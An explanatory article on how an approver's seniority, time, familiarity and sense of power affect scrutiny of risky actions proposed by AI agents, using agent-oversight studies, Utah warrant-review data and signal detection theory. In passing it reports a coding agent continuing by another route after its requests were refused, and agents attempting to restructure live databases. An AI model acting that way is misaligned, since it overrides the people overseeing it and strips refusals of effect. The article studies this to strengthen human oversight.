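# How an approver's seniority affects scrutiny of actions proposed by AI agents

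## Approval of agent actions and what seniority consists of

An AI agent is a system that carries out multi-step tasks by taking actions, such as running commands, changing files or sending payments. When an agent proposes a risky action, many organisations require a person, the approver, to consent before it takes effect. Suppose an online retailer's agent is repairing a faulty orders database. It proposes to delete the database and rebuild it from the latest backup, which was made at two in the morning, so every order placed since then would be lost. Either an engineer in his second year or the head of engineering must approve. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic's account of its own coding agent, lists similar real incidents, including attempts to restructure a live database.

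No known study settles which of the two would check the proposal more carefully, but indirect evidence suggests that different parts of seniority have different effects. Skill seems to help. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks to do with a coding agent and hid faults in some of the agent's code that the supplied tests did not reveal. The seven people who rated themselves advanced programmers fixed 57.1% of these faults and the six who rated themselves beginners fixed 16.7%, though these groups are small. Experience with agents made no measurable difference. Long exposure to approval requests may even reduce scrutiny. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked practitioners about such requests, and about a third said they had grown less careful over time. These findings concern skill and familiarity,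 not rank.

Salerno and colleagues left seniority out of their survey, so they could not compare senior with junior respondents. *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (2026) found that reviewers rated identical code lower when its supposed author was junior, and that this bias did not differ significantly between senior and junior reviewers. Because that result concerns the author's rank and the ratings reviewers gave, it does not show whether senior approvers catch more faults.

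### How an approval step works

Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, examined 21 agent systems in commercial or public use and found that 15 of them pause for a person's approval while the agent is working. Some systems pause before every command. Others let the agent work freely inside a sandbox, a closed-off area where it can do little harm, and pause only when an action would reach outside it. Others pause when an action matches a list of dangerous patterns, which might include deleting a database. In the strict form that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes, the agent goes no further until the user approves, rejects or modifies the action.

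Many systems let the approver only approve or reject a proposal, often with an option to allow all later requests of the same kind. A few let the approver edit the proposal. With an edit option, the head of engineering could have the agent build the new database beside the old one and keep both until the orders match, rather than having to refuse the repair or accept the deletion.

In *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026), a design for governing agents in companies, approval lets the action run and refusal ends it. If nobody answers in time, the system cancels the action or holds it, depending on the organisation's settings. In practice, a refusal may not stop the agent. One engineer told Salerno and colleagues about refusing several requests from a coding agent, which then carried on by another route. The engineer said it was unclear whether the new route respected the refusal. At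 the retailer, an approver who refuses the deletion might be asked ten minutes later to approve emptying every table.

How much an approver can find out depends heavily on what the screen shows. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) had 80 volunteers each decide on twelve requests from an agent, half of which broke the user's instructions. People who saw only a short description of the next action approved 55.0% of the forbidden requests. Those who saw the user's original instructions and a full log of earlier steps approved 32.5%. Another design combined the same facts into one statement of what the action would bring about, and people approved 24.2%, though the difference from the log design could be chance. Refusals of sound requests also rose, from 8.3% with the short description to 14.2% with the combined statement. In the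 database case, the short description would read "rebuild orders database from backup", and the hour of the backup would appear only in the log. Because executives often get the summary, a comparison of senior and junior approvers has to give both the same screen.

Approving individual actions is one of several ways to oversee an agent. In interviews with 17 developers, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, found people setting limits in advance, planning with the agent, watching it work and reviewing the result. Timing matters a great deal when an action is irreversible. A reviewer who reads the retailer's rebuild script the next morning may find the fault, but the orders will already be gone. Someone watching the agent run can interrupt it if they notice the problem in the seconds the deletion takes. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025),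 in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, accordingly treat the approver and the observer as separate roles.

Developers who review an agent's code carefully do not necessarily scrutinize its actions as closely. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share among the rest was 67%, and the difference was not statistically significant. The answers are self-reported, and some of the unreviewed actions were surely harmless. Still, a senior engineer's reputation for meticulous code review is weak evidence of how carefully she checks an agent's request to delete something.

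An approval step can also be a formality. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes grading agents by how independently they act. It would count an agent as person-approved only if records show that approvers take time over its proposals and sometimes edit or reject them. If approvers accept by reflex, the agent would go in the next, more independent grade, with agents that handle whole tasks and ask for help when unsure.

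### Six parts of seniority

Rank is a person's formal position, and experience is years of work in the field. The two usually rise together and bring other changes with them, so calling an approver "senior" does little to explain their behavior. Seniority is better divided into six parts: knowledge of the field, formal authority, time available per case, distance from the details, familiarity with the agent, and accountability for the result.

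Approvers who know the field know where to look. The head of engineering has probably seen a restoration go wrong, and her first question may be when the backup ran. The second-year engineer might read the whole command, see nothing wrong with its wording and approve it. But approvers who know the field also have reasons to stop checking early. Someone who has watched a hundred rebuilds succeed may recognise the type of action and not read the rest of the command.

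Formal authority is the right to consent or refuse on the organisation's behalf. The head can keep the shop offline for another hour without asking permission, so she can act on whatever she finds. Her junior colleague may find the same fault but give way to a product manager waiting at his desk. Hsu and colleagues list automatically routing high-risk work to senior reviewers as a control, and many organisations would do this by instinct. But few people will ask the head to show how she reached her decision, and engineers who know that she signs last may check less themselves.

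Time per case is the easiest part of seniority to quantify. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, the median decision took 16 seconds with the short description and 39 seconds with the full log. At forty proposals a day, an approver would need about 11 minutes with the short descriptions and 26 with the full logs. A head of engineering may not have 26 minutes, and a junior engineer may not either. One practitioner told Salerno and colleagues that with three hours left to deliver, "I'm not going to read anything". Approvers usually have less time as their rank rises, but an organisation can change how much time they have without changing their rank.

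Approvers' knowledge goes out of date as they move away from the details. Suppose the retailer's backups ran every hour when the head last worked on the database, and the second-year engineer has since helped move them to once a night. She knows far more about databases than he does, but he is the one who knows that half a day of orders is missing. Distance may also lead an approver to rely on indirect signs of quality. The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed had difficulty reviewing agent-written code, and some took passing tests as a guarantee that it was correct. A manager who no longer reads the code has even more reason to rely on tests. But distance can also give an approver a wider view. The head may know that the finance department closes its accounts tonight and needs the database intact.

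Junior staff are often more familiar with an agent than senior staff are, because they tend to do the work it is used for. A second-year engineer may have learned that the agent often rebuilds things it could repair, and so check its proposals more carefully. But he may equally have become less careful after approving two hundred of them without harm. An interviewee in the study by Salerno and colleagues said of repeated, similar requests, "So after that, I stopped caring". A head of engineering who seldom uses the agent has not formed this habit, but she also does not know the agent's usual mistakes.

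Answerability means having to explain the result and bear its consequences, as the head will have to explain the lost orders to the board. It ought to raise scrutiny, and Wu and colleagues cite an earlier survey of 448 Microsoft developers who would give an agent less independence when they were responsible for the outcome. But people who worry about blame don't always check. In Wu and colleagues' own survey, 46% feared having to answer for code that they only partly understood or no longer regarded as their own, and half agreed that they sometimes approved an agent's code without fully understanding it because a rewrite would take too long. Answerability can also lead approvers to put their effort into protecting themselves, for example by insisting on a ticket number and a second signature, neither of which shows when the backup was made. And the second-year engineer has less reason to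 check at all if he believes the blame will fall on whoever gave the agent the right to delete databases.

### Two rival expectations

Rubber-stamping means approving without an examination that could have led to refusal. Speed alone does not show it, since the head can open the log, read the backup's timestamp and approve within ten seconds. An engineer who would never dare to refuse is rubber-stamping even after reading every line. Rubber-stamping can result from hurry, automation bias or habituation. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking for oneself, as when an approver assumes that the agent must have looked at the backup already. Habituation is a decline in attention after many similar, mostly harmless requests, and it could lead an approver to treat the deletion as just another prompt.

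Senior people may check less because they have been right often enough to trust a quick impression, are busy, and no longer do the work in which the faults arise. Or they may check better, because they have seen more failures, can tell an unusual request from a routine one, and know which single fact would make a plausible proposal dangerous. Senior engineers expressed both views in *From Junior to Senior* (2026), an interview study of software work with agents. Several described themselves as a guard against bad practice in the AI-assisted code that juniors submit. One of them also warned that agents produce so much code that a senior reviewer may tire, or trust the junior, and approve code they should have rejected. These are engineers' impressions, and they concern review of a colleague's finished code, not approval of an agent's proposed actions.

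Under both expectations, senior people approve quickly, so approval time cannot show which one is correct. The expectations differ on faulty proposals. A confident and busy approver would approve them along with the sound ones, whereas an expert who knows where to look would reject them and few others.

Both can also be true of the same person, because catching a fault requires both examining the proposal and recognising the fault. Dissanayake and colleagues observed 71 attempts at tasks with a hidden fault. In 65 of them the participant did some checking beyond the compulsory tests, but only 28 ended with the fault repaired. Invented figures show how this affects the choice of approver. If the head of engineering properly examines three in ten proposals and recognises nine in ten of the faults in them, she catches 27% of faulty proposals. If the second-year engineer examines eight in ten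 and recognises four in ten of the faults, he catches 32%. If the head has enough time to examine six in ten, she catches 54%. This calculation leaves out that an expert may also be better at choosing which proposals to examine.

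## Telling a checked approval from a rubber stamp

Outsiders can rarely see how many proposals an approver properly examines, or how many faults she would recognise. They usually have a log of who approved what and when. The fullest analysis of such a log for approvers with high authority concerns judges, not people who work with AI agents. *Unwarranted Warrants?* (de Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley, 2025) covers 33,465 search warrant applications that Utah police officers filed electronically between March 2017 and January 2020 and that nearly 120 judges decided.

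The search warrant procedure resembles an approval step for an agent. A police officer fills in a template and states the facts in a sworn affidavit. The judge on call receives an alert and opens the document. With nobody arguing against the application, the judge decides whether the facts give probable cause, meaning that a reasonable person would expect the search to produce evidence of a crime.

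### Approval rates

Utah's judges approved 93% of applications at first submission and 98% eventually, excluding those that officers withdrew. These approval rates could result from rubber-stamping or from careful judges reviewing the work of careful police. Officers know the standard, which is fairly low, and gain nothing from an application that fails.

High approval rates are hard to interpret when faults are rare. Suppose 5% of an agent's proposals are faulty. An approver who never makes a mistake approves 95% of proposals, only five percentage points less than one who approves everything. An approver who rejects 5% at random also approves 95%. Patent grant rates are ambiguous for the same reason.

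Differences between approvers are more informative, provided the approvers receive similar proposals. De Figueiredo and colleagues found that even within a single judicial district, some judges approved nearly every application while others approved less than 80%. But police officers told the researchers that they often held an application back until a more favourable judge came on duty, so the judges may not have seen the same mix of applications. This can happen wherever staff choose who approves. Screening also affects the mix, since a head of engineering who sees only proposals her team has already screened will have few faulty ones to refuse.

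### Time in the queue and time on the screen

A log may record when a proposal arrived, when the approver opened it and when she decided. The time before opening mostly reflects whether the approver was busy or asleep. If the retailer's agent asks at midnight to delete the orders database, and the head of engineering approves at eight after a five-second look, a log without the opening time would make this look like an eight-hour review. Utah's early data on warrants also lacked the opening time. According to The Salt Lake Tribune's *New data show Utah judges are often spending less than three minutes* (2018), half of the warrants in 2016 took ten minutes or less from submission to approval. The system later began to record when the judge opened the application, and in the year from April 2017 nearly 60% of approvals came within three minutes of opening.

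Over the whole study, the median time from opening to decision was three minutes, and one application in ten took a minute or less. Approvals took a median of 2 minutes 50 seconds and refusals 6 minutes 54 seconds. The researchers think that judges expected to approve and slowed down when something looked wrong, though refusing also takes longer because the judge must give a reason. In the podcast episode *Do Judges Actually Read Search Warrants?* (Proof Over Precedent, 2026), they described the interval as the longest time a judge could have spent on the document, since it includes preparing the warrant and clicking through the system. A very short interval can therefore rule out a proper reading, but a long one is weak evidence of one because the judge may have left the document open while doing something else.

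De Figueiredo and colleagues compared these times with the length of each approved affidavit. The median affidavit had 979 words, and an average adult reads 238 words of nonfiction a minute. Many approvals were too quick for the judge to have read the whole text, even at 650 words a minute. The researchers concluded that judges skimmed or did not finish at least half of the affidavits they approved. Much of an affidavit is standard wording and an account of the officer's career, which makes this finding less damning. The facts alone had a median length of 465 words, which takes about two minutes to read at ordinary speed. A typical approval left enough time to read the facts but little time to think about them.

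The fastest approvals are harder to defend. Excluding drunk-driving cases and resubmissions, the researchers found 1,863 approvals that took a minute or less. These affidavits were about as long as the others, with a median of 438 words of facts, and the median decision took 43 seconds. Reading the facts in that time would require a speed of roughly 600 words a minute, but Hashimoto, a linguist, told the podcast that about 500 is the upper limit even for skimming. One judge took 46 seconds to approve a no-knock night-time search that the officer had justified in nearly 2,700 words.

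Easy cases do not explain the short review times overall. When the researchers left out drunk-driving warrants, the median approval time rose only to 3 minutes 11 seconds. It was 2 minutes 53 seconds for first submissions and 2 minutes 38 seconds for affidavits with no near-duplicate. The researchers also found that length and review time hardly correlate (0.069, where 1 would be a perfect match), but this is weaker evidence of careless reading because a few documents left open for many hours can obscure such a correlation. Each additional 600 words went with about one more minute of review once the researchers controlled for the type of case, the judge's background and other factors.

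Utah's courts dispute the figures. KSL NewsRadio's *Researchers question time spent approving search warrants. Utah Judiciary disagrees with conclusions* (2026) reports the judiciary's statement that it pointed out inaccurate data and flawed methods almost a year before publication, and that the researchers did not make the corrections it suggested. The judiciary did not identify the errors in its statement. It also said that, by its own data, judges spend an average of about 12 minutes on a warrant. That average is compatible with a median of three minutes, because a few very long intervals raise the average but hardly move the median. In the study's data, the average was nearly 23 minutes, or 9 after the researchers removed the 17 longest reviews. An organisation that wants to know how its approvers usually behave should look at the median and the fastest tenth of reviews.

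Timestamps also miss work that approvers do elsewhere. Judge Todd Shaughnessy told The Salt Lake Tribune (2019) that an officer may have phoned beforehand to discuss the case. He also said that officers sometimes file as many as 70 nearly identical affidavits about one crime scene, and that he then skips to the sentence or two that differ. Repetition doesn't explain the short review times for affidavits without near-duplicates, but earlier phone calls might. The researchers understood from conversations with judges that such contact is fairly rare. It may be common in a company, though. A head of engineering who discussed the database repair at the morning meeting may need only seconds to approve it in the afternoon.

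Judges decided all of these applications, so the study cannot show an effect of rank. It did find that, with the length and type of warrant and other factors held constant, judges spent about 13 seconds less on an approved application for each year they had served, or more than two minutes less after ten years. They may have learned where to look or stopped looking as hard. The researchers add that long-serving judges may have been able to choose shifts with simpler cases.

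Judges' length of service had no clear link with the approval rate in the full data. In their appendix, de Figueiredo and colleagues report a small link, but only among some 1,500 resubmissions. For refused applications, they had to infer from shift patterns which judge had decided. Even a firm finding of no link would not prove that experienced judges caught as many faults as newer ones, because catching more faults barely changes the approval rate when few applications are faulty. Legal training mattered more. The odds of approval by a judge with a law degree were about 0.4 times those for a judge without one, though only about 7% of the judges lacked one. That result concerns knowledge of the field rather than seniority, and nobody knows whether the additional refusals were right.

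### Comments, edits and known faults

Comments and edits can come closer to showing what an approver noticed. A Utah judge who refuses an application can send the officer comments on what was wrong with it. In 2019 campaigners wanted judges who approve an application to highlight or write down the passage that established probable cause. If the head of engineering commented on the hour of the backup, that would be good evidence that she had read the log. A comment like "Looks good" would not show this, and an approver who has to write something may soon paste in the same sentence every time. Edits are also ambiguous, because tidying the code comments in a deletion script does not make the deletion safer, and someone who has thoroughly examined a sound proposal may find nothing to change.

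Michael Drechsel, an administrator of Utah's courts, told The Salt Lake Tribune that critics should ask whether judges approve warrants they ought to refuse, not how long they take. He said he had seen no sign of such approvals. Steven Burton, of the state's association of criminal defence lawyers, argued that a judge who approves without reading carefully is right only by chance. Such a judge is rubber-stamping even if every warrant turns out to be sound, but only Drechsel's measure shows how much protection the approval gives. His measure amounts to the catch rate, the share of faulty proposals that an approver refuses or corrects. An approver can reach a perfect catch rate by refusing everything, so an organisation also needs to measure the false-refusal rate, the share of sound proposals that the approver refuses.

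Neither rate can be calculated from a log alone, because the log does not record which proposals were faulty. Waiting for faults to surface does not reliably supply that information. A faulty warrant in Utah usually comes to light only if a defence lawyer challenges it in court, and one judge told The Salt Lake Tribune that he had seen two such challenges in six years. When a search finds nothing, there is usually no prosecution and so no challenge. Even when a challenge succeeds, the judge who approved the warrant seldom learns anything from it, because a different judge usually handles the trial, as the researchers explained on Proof Over Precedent. Agents' faults can stay hidden in the same way. Outcomes also cannot show whether a refusal was necessary, because the refused proposal never runs.

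De Figueiredo and colleagues therefore read some of the warrants themselves. In a random sample of 231 approved applications, they found several with weak grounds. They also read 40 applications that judges had approved within a minute. In one, the officer had entered "a rose gold iPhone" as the premises to be searched and named no owner. The judge approved it after 39 seconds. On its face, the warrant allowed police to seize anyone's rose gold iPhone.

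Such cases show that judges missed faults. Calculating a catch rate also requires the number of faulty applications they refused, but the researchers could not obtain the text of refused applications. To measure a catch rate, an organisation has to know which proposals were faulty without relying on the approver's decision. It can plant faults, known as seeded faults, or have experts re-examine a random sample of past proposals, including refused ones.

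### Sensitivity and threshold

An organisation that knows both rates can measure separately how well an approver tells faulty proposals from sound ones and how readily she refuses. Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, does this with a simple model in which each proposal arouses some suspicion and the approver refuses when her suspicion passes a threshold. Faulty proposals arouse more suspicion on average, but some look harmless, and some sound proposals look alarming. The model assumes that suspicion follows a bell curve for each kind of proposal and that the two curves have the same width.

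Sensitivity, or d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations:

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-refusal rate)

The function z converts a rate into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% about −1. An approver who cannot tell faulty proposals from sound ones has a d′ of 0. The threshold for refusing, c, is

c = −[z(catch rate) + z(false-refusal rate)] / 2

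It is 0 when the threshold lies midway between the two curves and positive when the threshold is higher, meaning the approver needs more suspicion before she refuses. Neither formula works if a rate is exactly 0% or 100%. A common fix is to add 0.5 to each of the four counts used to calculate the rates.

Suppose a senior and a junior approver each decide on the same 1,000 proposals, of which 50 are faulty. The figures are invented.

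| | Senior | Junior |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty proposals refused (of 50) | 25 | 30 |
| Sound proposals refused (of 950) | 5 | 90 |
| Approval rate | 97% | 88% |
| Catch rate | 50% | 60% |
| False-refusal rate | 0.5% | 9.5% |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 2.56 | 1.57 |
| Threshold, c | 1.28 | 0.53 |
| Faulty proposals approved | 25 | 20 |

For the senior, z(catch rate) is 0 and z(false-refusal rate) is about −2.56, which gives a d′ of 2.56 and a c of 1.28. She is much better than the junior at telling faulty proposals from sound ones, but she lets five more faults through because she rarely refuses a proposal.

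Whether the senior or the junior approver does less damage depends on what each kind of error costs. If a needless refusal costs $100 in delay and a missed fault costs $1,000, the senior's errors cost $25,500 and the junior's cost $29,000. If a missed fault instead costs $10,000, as losing half a day's orders easily might, the senior's errors cost $250,500 and the junior's cost $209,000. The junior's errors cost less in total once a missed fault costs more than 17 times as much as a needless refusal.

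The junior should not take over on this evidence. Under the model, if the senior lowered her threshold until she refused as many sound proposals as he does, she would catch about 45 of the 50 faults, and her errors would cost roughly $60,000. On the model's assumptions, she now refuses a proposal only when it is at least 58% likely to be faulty, while he refuses at about 11%. When a missed fault costs a hundred times as much as a needless refusal, refusing anything more than about 1% likely to be faulty minimizes the expected cost. For the senior, that would mean refusing about a quarter of all sound proposals. Few teams would tolerate this for long, so it may be better to give her information that raises her sensitivity.

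The experiment by Hossain and colleagues suggests that better information can make people both warier and better at recognising forbidden requests. Calculated from the published rates, d′ is about 1.26 when volunteers saw the short description of the next action and 1.77 when they saw the combined statement of its effects, while c falls from 0.76 to 0.19. These values are rough because the rates pool many people.

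A high c does not always mean that the approver demands strong grounds for refusing. Suppose the senior approves half of the proposals without opening them, then examines the rest carefully and refuses all 25 faulty ones and only 5 sound ones. Every figure in her column of the table would be the same. Telling her to be more suspicious would not help her catch the 25 faults she never looks at. She needs more time or fewer proposals. Timestamps can help tell these cases apart. If she approved most of the faulty proposals she missed within a few seconds, she probably did not examine them. If she spent several minutes on each, she either failed to recognise the faults or did not think them serious enough to justify refusal.

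## What holding power does to checking

A log may record that a senior approver decided within seconds, but not the reason. One possible reason is power itself, which psychologists usually define as having more control than others over things people value. A head of engineering, for example, has power through control of budgets, assignments and promotions. To study the effects of power, researchers give randomly chosen people a little of it, or the feeling of it, for a few minutes and then observe how they treat risks and information. Because the choice is random, differences in experience, free time or familiarity with an agent cannot explain the results. The participants mostly judged things like advertisements and job applicants, not proposals from an AI agent.

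### Optimism about risk

In 2003, Keltner, Gruenfeld and Anderson proposed the best-known theory of these effects, approach-inhibition theory. They argued that powerful people meet many rewards and few threats, so they look for what they might gain, judge quickly and act readily. People without power depend on others who can punish them, so they watch for threats, think more deliberately and hold back. Faced with the retailer's request to delete the orders database, the head of engineering would think first of getting the shop back online, while the second-year engineer would think of what could go wrong.

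Anderson and Galinsky (2006) tested the part about risk in the five studies of *Power, Optimism, and Risk-Taking*. People who generally felt powerful, and people the researchers had prompted to feel powerful, judged risks more optimistically. In a face-to-face negotiation, those with a stronger sense of power took the risk of revealing more about what they wanted. Optimism about the risks, rather than confidence in one's own abilities, explained these effects. On this account, the head would approve the deletion because she thinks it unlikely to lose any orders, not because she trusts herself to recover them. The participants were students, according to a 2006 Newswise release, though the release applied the findings to chief executives and heads of state.

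A much larger experiment gives less support. In *The problem of demand effects in power studies*, Khademi, Schmid Mast and colleagues (2021) recruited 1,752 people online and kept about 1,630 after excluding careless or unusable responses. Some recalled a time when they had power over someone. Others were given modest but real power to divide lottery tickets among five strangers as they liked. The comparison groups recalled being in someone else's power or watched another person divide the tickets. Everyone then rated their willingness to take risks and played two games for money. In one, each pump of a digital balloon earned a point but might burst the balloon and wipe out that round's points. In the other, players chose between a certain payment and an even chance of winning $7.

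Power raised the self-rating by 0.17 on a seven-point scale, about a tenth of a standard deviation, and had no detectable effect in either game. The games are the better guide to approvers because choices in them also had real consequences, but they are imperfect because the players risked their own winnings, while an approver mostly risks her employer's data.

### Power before and after reading

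Willingness to take risks affects how an approver responds to a danger she knows about, while scrutiny determines whether she finds out about it. Briñol, Petty and colleagues (2007) studied something closer to scrutiny by measuring how far people's opinions depended on the quality of an argument. In this method, researchers show each person either a strong or a weak version of the same message about a product. Attentive readers should like the product much more after the strong version than after the weak one. If the two groups give similar ratings, they probably did not weigh the arguments. The gap between the ratings is comparable to an approver's sensitivity, d′, because both measure how well people tell good from bad.

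In an experiment described in Ohio State University's *When People Feel Powerful, They Ignore New Opinions, Study Finds* (2008), college students first acted out a scene in pairs, one as a boss and the other as an employee who took orders. Then, in what they believed was a separate study, they read an advertisement for a mobile phone. The strong version mentioned that the phone recharged in five minutes, and the weak version praised its currency converter. The employees' ratings depended on which version they had read, while the bosses' ratings hardly did. Petty concluded that the bosses "obviously weren't paying attention".

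The ratings alone do not prove this, because the bosses may have read the arguments and given them little weight. A negotiation experiment by Galinsky, Magee and colleagues, in *Power Reduces the Press of the Situation* (2008), makes this a real possibility. Powerful participants were as aware of their opponent's reputation as other participants were, but it influenced them less. The distinction matters when an organisation wants to improve an approval screen, because moving the hour of the backup to the top would help a head of engineering who does not read the log but would do little for one who reads the hour and decides that it cannot matter.

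Briñol and colleagues also reversed the order. Students read the advertisement and wrote down their thoughts, then played boss or employee, and then rated the phone. Now the quality of the arguments affected the bosses' ratings more than the employees'. The researchers propose that power makes people confident in whatever they already think. People who feel powerful before reading trust their existing opinion and see little need for new information, while people who feel powerful after reading trust their reaction to the message. In a further experiment that used only strong arguments, people who felt powerful before the message were less persuaded than the powerless, and people who felt powerful after it were more persuaded, according to *Power and Persuasion* (2017), a review of this research.

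An approver could be in either situation. Suppose the head of engineering has just chaired a meeting and opens the request already believing that the agent is reliable. Her confidence gives her a reason to approve without opening the log. Now suppose she has read the log, noticed that the backup dates from two in the morning, and then remembers that the final decision is hers. Power would make her trust her suspicion and refuse. But if she had skimmed the log and mistaken the deletion for a routine rebuild, power would make her more confident in approving it.

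Her junior colleague, by contrast, may read every line and notice the hour but then doubt himself, perhaps because he assumes that the agent has allowed for it. In the earlier invented example, he caught 32% of faulty proposals and the head caught 27%, on the assumption that both refuse whenever they recognise a fault. If he refuses in only three out of four such cases, he catches 24%, fewer than she does.

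The effect on reading probably does not apply to every decision. *Power and Persuasion* uses a model of attitude change in which power alters how much people think only when other factors have not already determined it. Someone with five seconds to decide will read little, whatever her rank. Almost anyone would read on after seeing that customer data would be permanently lost. Power should matter most for proposals that look fairly ordinary, such as the retailer's request if it appears on the screen as "rebuild orders database from backup".

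### Careless approval and careless refusal

*The Experience versus the Expectations of Power* (Rucker, Hu and Galinsky, 2014) repeated the test in which people think about power before they read. In the first experiment, 148 students recalled a time when they had power over someone or someone had power over them. Half described what happened and how they felt. The other half named the role they had held and described what people generally expect of someone in it. All of them then read a weak application for a chef's job, followed by a strong one, and rated how suitable each candidate was. In the second experiment, 250 people recruited online imagined being a boss or an employee and wrote about either the feelings or the expectations that go with the role. Each then read strong or weak arguments for a new snack and rated it.

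The average ratings, on seven-point scales, were as follows.

| | Wrote about feelings: powerful | Wrote about feelings: powerless | Wrote about expectations: powerful | Wrote about expectations: powerless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak chef | 4.39 | 3.12 | 3.14 | 4.30 |
| Strong chef | 5.55 | 5.26 | 5.44 | 5.70 |
| Snack, weak arguments | 4.50 | 4.28 | 4.40 | 4.65 |
| Snack, strong arguments | 4.80 | 5.57 | 5.52 | 4.52 |

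Among people who wrote about their feelings, the powerful distinguished less between good and bad than the powerless did, as Briñol and colleagues also found. They rated the two chefs about one point closer together than the powerless did, a difference of a little over half a standard deviation. The corresponding result for the snack fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07). Among people who wrote about expectations, the powerful distinguished more than the powerless in both experiments.

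The table also shows that the less careful readers were too generous to the weak chef candidate but undervalued the strong version of the snack. They rated the strong candidate and the weak version of the snack much as the other readers did. This pattern held under both kinds of writing task, although the less careful readers were the powerful in one and the powerless in the other. Rucker and colleagues suggest that the result for the chefs may have arisen because everyone read the weak application first.

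Whether an approver errs towards approving or refusing probably depends on what she already thinks of the agent. In signal detection terms, less scrutiny means lower sensitivity, and her opinion of the agent helps to set her threshold for refusing. A head of engineering who considers the agent reliable would approve the deletion. One who remembers an agent emptying a table last spring might refuse it without noticing the time of the backup, and would refuse a sound repair just as readily. Her catch rate would look excellent, and only her false-refusal rate would show that she had not been checking. *Power and Persuasion* also cites evidence that people in powerful roles concentrate on information that supports their expectations, which would reinforce a habit of either approving or refusing.

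Research on advice gives another reason to expect refusals from powerful approvers. In 2011, See, Morrison and colleagues found that power makes people more confident, so they ignore advice and their later judgments become less accurate. Rucker and colleagues list this study and one by Tost, Gino and Larrick (2012) among those in which powerful people rejected advice. An agent's proposal is in effect advice to take an action, so power might make an approver less prone to automation bias. A head of engineering may also be used to people justifying their requests, and so may refuse an agent that gives no good reason, though these experiments did not test that.

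People who are less influenced by a suggestion can also come up with better alternatives. In an experiment by Galinsky and colleagues, 52 students completed word fragments, and half of them were given fragments that formed words related to power, such as "boss" and "authority". All the students then invented names for products such as pasta and painkillers after seeing examples that shared the same few endings. Although they were told not to copy the examples, most of their names used those endings. Students who had completed the power words avoided the endings in 40% of their names, compared with 18% for the other students. The difference is large, about three quarters of a standard deviation, but the sample was small. An approver who is less attached to the agent's plan may be quicker to think of an alternative, such as building the new database beside the old one.

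But the same independence does harm when the advice is right. The agent may note that the backup is from two in the morning, and the second-year engineer may mention that backups no longer run every hour. A head who discounts both because she remembers hourly backups will approve the deletion the agent proposed, despite the agent's own warning.

### Responsibility, mixed feelings and insecure power

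Before their main experiments, Rucker and colleagues asked 90 people how powerful or powerless people behave. Respondents expected the powerful to process information more carefully, rating them an average of 5.07 on a seven-point scale, against 3.82 for the powerless. This may explain why writing about expectations reversed the effect. People who had described what others expect of a boss then behaved as they thought a boss should. Feeling less powerful was not the reason, since in a separate check people in the powerful groups felt about equally powerful after either writing task.

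Other research suggests the same. Anderson and Galinsky found that power had a weaker effect on risk-taking when the powerful person felt responsible. *Power and Persuasion* cites an experiment by Min and Kim (2013) in which powerful people processed information more thoroughly than powerless people when they had a goal of doing so. The same head of engineering might therefore skim a request that interrupts her dinner but read it closely if she regards checking the agent as part of her job. Her wider goals probably matter too. Galinsky and colleagues argue that power makes people less sensitive to information in general but more sensitive to information that serves their goals. If her goal that evening is to reopen the shop, she may pay close attention to how long the rebuild will take and overlook what it will erase.

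The review also predicts that power will affect judgments of familiar and unfamiliar job candidates differently. Powerful people would rely on their existing opinion of a candidate they already know and give the application less attention. If the candidate is a stranger, they might feel responsible for the decision and read more. If the same applies to agents, a senior approver would check a newly installed agent most closely and become less careful as she forms an opinion of it. Researchers comparing senior and junior approvers could easily mistake this combined effect of power and familiarity for an effect of rank.

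Power can also slow a decision down. Durso, Briñol and Petty (2016) ran two experiments in which participants read about an employee whose behaviour was entirely good, entirely bad or mixed. The researchers then made them feel powerful or powerless and asked them to decide about promoting or firing the employee. When the behaviour was all good or all bad, the powerful participants decided faster than the powerless ones. When it was mixed, they decided more slowly and were more inclined to put the decision off. The explanation is again that power makes people more confident in their own thoughts, and someone who is sure of the reasons both for and against finds it harder to choose.

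Many proposals come with evidence both for and against them. The retailer's rebuild script, for example, may have passed every test while the log shows an old backup. A powerful approver who has noticed both might hesitate for longer than a junior one, though she is not necessarily gathering more information in that time. The effect of the delay depends on the system. If unanswered requests expire, the delay amounts to a refusal, but if a colleague is allowed to step in after ten minutes, the decision may pass to someone who has not read the log.

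Studies disagree about whether insecure power makes people more cautious. Maner and colleagues (2007) found that people who strongly wanted power made more cautious choices when they had it but might lose it. Jordan, Sivanathan and Galinsky (2011) found that people with insecure power took more risks than people whose power was secure. A new manager on probation might therefore be more cautious or take more risks.

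Power may also affect people differently according to their habits. *Power boosts reliance on preferred processing styles* proposes that power strengthens a person's preferred way of handling information, though its first study involved only 50 students, with an average age under 17. If the idea is right, a head of engineering who has always read the logs would read them no less after gaining authority, while one who has always trusted her instincts would trust them more. An average over many senior approvers could then show no effect even if power had changed how most of them work.

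### A few minutes of power and years of rank

Most of this evidence depends on brief tasks that may not do what researchers intend. In the version that *Power shapes power construal* describes, participants spent at least a minute writing at least 50 words about a time when they had power or lacked it. The task mentions power openly, so participants may guess what the researchers expect and behave accordingly. When Khademi and colleagues asked people to pick the hypothesis from a list and say which way the effect ran, 39% of those who had done the recall task answered correctly, compared with 20% of those in the lottery-ticket groups. Among people who were also asked how powerful they felt straight after the recall task, as many studies do, the share was 46%. In the lottery-ticket groups, only 7% of people who were not asked how powerful they felt guessed correctly.

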